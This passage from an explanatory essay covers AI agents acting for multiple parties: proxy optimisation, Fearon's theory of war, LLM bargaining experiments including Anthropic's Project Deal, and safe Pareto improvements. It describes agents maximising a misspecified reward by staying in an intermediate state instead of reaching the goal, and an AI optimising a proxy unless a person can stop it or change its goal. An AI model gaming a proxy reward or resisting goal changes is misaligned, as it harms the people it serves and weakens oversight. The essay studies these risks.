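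Under this assumption, the person is sure to gain from small enough changes if the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. When the farm has 2 units of crops and 8 of soil, a little more crop adds four times as much utility as the same amount of extra soil, so crops are the right proxy. At 5 units of each, both add the same utility, and the farmer should stop the AI or change its instructions.

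In this model, efficiency can contribute to safety only if the person picks the right proxy, the robot works slowly enough for the person to react, and the robot lets the person change its goal. The model includes only one person, however, and a neighbour who wants the farm to produce less would count the same improvements as losses.

Researchers have continued to study how hard an AI should optimise an imperfect goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation to reduce the risk from such goals.

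*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that an error in a proxy can do serious harm even if the proxy leaves nothing out. In its main example, an agent passes through a useful intermediate state to reach a goal, then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 points and each attempt takes 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 points per step. If the designer mistakenly gives 5 points for each step spent in the intermediate state, an agent that maximises its average score will stay there and never reach the goal, much as a charity might raise money very efficiently but never spend it.

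### Avoiding costly conflict

War destroys lives and property, so two governments could both do better by agreeing to its likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to.

Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100 to each. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, but whoever wins, A would lose 10 and B would lose 15 from the fighting. On average, war gives A 60 − 10 = 50 and B 40 − 15 = 25. Any agreement that gives A between 50 and 75, and B the rest, is at least as good as war for both. Fearon gave three reasons why rational governments might still fight.

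Each side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose A has secret missiles that raise its chance of winning to 90 percent, so it expects 80 from a war. B doesn't know about the missiles and will let A have at most 75. A could announce them, but a bluffing country would make the same announcement, and revealing where the missiles are might help B destroy them.

A promise may also be impossible to enforce. Suppose everybody knows that A will have a 90 percent chance of winning next year. A could then insist on at least 80, leaving B with no more than 20. B can expect 25 from fighting now, so it may attack even if A sincerely promises not to use its new strength.

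Finally, the parties may be unable to divide what they are fighting over, such as a throne. Fearon found this explanation less convincing, since one side can usually offer the other money or something else in return.

AI agents could fail to agree for the same reasons. They might reduce the first problem by letting each other inspect their data, but a principal with secrets to protect could forbid it.

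Avoiding war doesn't show that an agent is safe, though. If A were certain to win a war without losses, it could demand the whole territory, and B would do best to hand it over. Neither side would waste resources on fighting. An agent that helped A become this strong would therefore have an excellent record of avoiding destructive conflict.

Fearon's argument also assumes that each side wants to avoid its own losses and gains nothing from the other's. If A and B each counted the other's war costs as a gain, fighting would be worth 60 − 10 + 15 = 65 to A and 40 − 15 + 10 = 35 to B. These add up to 100, so no division of the territory would be better than war for both.

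### AI agents that bargain for opposing sides

In experiments with bargaining agents, researchers can measure waste separately from who benefits. If a seller would accept as little as $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100, a sale creates a total gain of $40. The price divides that gain between them. The agents waste some or all of the gain if they fail to agree or take so long that the bicycle is worth less to the buyer.

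*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had pairs of language models negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent tried to get the lowest price within a budget, and the seller's agent, which had an estimate of the wholesale cost, tried to make the most profit. The study tested nine models, all now fairly old, and let each negotiation run for up to 30 rounds.

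Zhu and colleagues tested how skill affected the division of money by comparing 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing of models they examined. Their baseline used DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, for both buyer and seller. Giving the seller a weaker model reduced what the seller received by about 7 to 14 percent, while giving the buyer a weaker model raised what the buyer paid by about 1 to 2 percent. Because all these negotiations ended in a sale, the money one principal lost went to the other.

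In some negotiation tests, Zhu and colleagues set the buyer's budget at 80 percent of the wholesale cost, so no price could respect both principals' limits. The right result was no deal, but some agents made one anyway. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, sold below cost at a rate of almost 18.5 percent in this setting. Other weak agents kept haggling until they reached the 30-round limit. A test that rewarded either agreement or hard bargaining would therefore favour one of these failures.

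In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) measured both the total gain and its division in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent bargained over quantity and payment, and only the buyer's agent knew how much demand to expect. The agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of cases and achieved 95.4 percent of the largest possible total gain, assuming delay costs nothing.

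But they were slow, taking about 3 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in Liang and Xu's theoretical benchmark. In the experiment, each further round reduced the value of an agreement. If the reduction is 10 percent per round, for example, a deal in the third round is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the same deal in the first. Depending on the size of the reduction, delay destroyed between 21 and 34 percent of the largest possible gain. Liang and Xu regard these figures as a stress test rather than an estimate of the actual cost of delay to a company.

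More capable models created more value. The strongest group achieved 98.9 percent of the possible gain before accounting for the cost of delay, compared with 91 percent for the weakest. The strongest group never accepted a contract that would lose money for one side, while the weakest did so in 19.2 percent of negotiations.

The division of the gain followed a different pattern. The table shows the buyer's share when models from the same company bargained with each other.

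| Company | Buyer's average share |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% |
| Google | 50% |
| Alibaba | 70% |

Alibaba's strongest model was good at creating value, but it kept only 27 percent of that value when it sold to strong models from other companies. Instructions mattered even more, since how patient the researchers told each agent to be accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the gain was divided. Someone who looked only at the total gain could therefore rate two agents equally good even though one got the seller much less.

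Both of these studies used invented transactions, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded things that people owned. Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained on their behalf without further instructions. The employees carried out the deals from one market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

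In two parallel runs, Anthropic gave each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

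The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants gave deals made by the two models average ratings of 4.05 and 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. They may have had good reasons, since people care about what they bought as well as the price. But the experiment suggests that smooth trading and satisfied users are poor evidence that an agent has served both sides equally well. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the gap could be larger or smaller in a less friendly market.

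### Making only Pareto improvements

An AI that made only Pareto improvements would avoid some of these problems, because it could never harm one listed party to help another. With the hostile council, though, it could never change plans. With a town that simply wants water, it could switch from S, the leaky plan, only to Q, and it couldn't switch from P at all, so the changes it may make depend on which plan it starts with.

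This creates an incentive to manipulate the baseline. Suppose the reservoir is running Q. Without maintenance, the water main will burst, and the farm and the town will each score 1.

| Starting point | Farm | Town | Plans the AI may switch to |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | None |
| Q | 7 | 5 | None |
| R | 2 | 9 | None |
| S | 4 | 4 | Q |
| Burst main | 1 | 1 | Q, R or S |

The AI is not allowed to switch from Q to R, because the farm would lose 5 points. But if an operator who sides with the town neglects the main until it bursts, switching to R becomes a Pareto improvement, and the AI is allowed to do it. The operator has then taken 5 points from the farm in two steps, without the AI breaking its rule.

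A designer could prevent this by comparing each plan with what would have happened under proper maintenance, but she would then have to define proper maintenance and predict its results. Today's situation is an easier baseline to check, but using it rewards this kind of neglect.

### Very large gains

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks advanced AI could make agreement easier by making the gains from it very large. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he argued that if resources could grow many times over, many different outcomes would leave everyone far better off than today. Trying to take a larger share would then risk a great deal for a comparatively small benefit.

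Suppose two countries have 50 units of wealth each. If they cooperate, the total grows and they share it equally. Either could instead try to seize 90 percent of the larger total, but if the attempt fails, the total doesn't grow and that country keeps its 50. Suppose each country's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that doubling its wealth is equally valuable whether it is rich or poor. The table shows the probability of success above which the attempt is worthwhile.

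| Total wealth after growth | Share under agreement | Amount if seizure succeeds | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 55 | 99 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 89% |

With the larger gain, a country would have to be very confident before giving up the agreement. The result depends partly on the assumption about utility. If each extra unit of wealth were equally valuable, the required chance would be 10 percent in the first row and 55 percent in the second.

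The argument also assumes that growth depends on cooperation and that both sides believe they will receive their shares. A country that expected its rival to spend the new wealth on weapons might prefer to stay poor. A government that cares only about being richer than its neighbour gains nothing from a hundredfold increase in the total.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Even parties that would both gain from an agreement may disagree about what will happen without one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash. A coin toss to decide who swerves would prevent that, but if each player expects the other to swerve, both will think they can do better without the coin.

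In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this disagreement. A safe Pareto improvement changes the instructions that principals give their agents so that no principal is worse off, however the agents would have played under the old instructions.

In the paper's main example, two countries send representatives to settle a dispute over territory. Each representative can bring military force or not, and can demand the territory or refrain. A country that comes without force when the other brings it gets −5, while the other gets 5, so both bring force. If both then demand the territory, they fight. The countries could instead tell their representatives to bring no force but to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as a war.

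| Choices | Result with force | Result without force | Scores the representatives use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives use the same scores as before, so they have the same reasons to demand or refrain. If they would have fought, they still make the same clashing demands, but each country now gets 1 instead of −3. The result doesn't change in the other three cases. The countries can accept the new instructions without agreeing about which case they are in.

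Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option that is worse for them than another option whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options. Both countries must be able to verify the instructions, since either could gain by secretly sending soldiers. The agreement must also not change which representatives the countries choose. If a clash of demands no longer leads to war, a country may send somebody more aggressive, and the territory may go to a different country than it would have without the agreement.

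*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) achieves something similar through renegotiation. Each party writes a program that works out what the parties' ordinary programs would do. If the result would be wasteful, the new programs replace it with one that is better for both parties.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the parties make payments. In their version of Chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash and gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The players first promise to carry out a particular action for each result of a symbolic version of the game, then play that version by writing down their choices. These promises and payments replace every score *v* with 0.5*v* + 2.5.

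| Choices | Original scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each player ranks the four results in the same order as before and does no worse in any row. The player who dares while the other swerves still gets more, so if the original division was unfair, the new one is unfair in the same direction.

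The method also requires that a Pareto improvement be possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if the players can trade with an outside party whose payments depend on the symbolic result, a safe Pareto improvement exists under very mild assumptions, essentially that the players' scores don't always add up to the same total. This excludes the farm and a council whose scores are exactly the negative of the farm's, because their scores always add up to zero.
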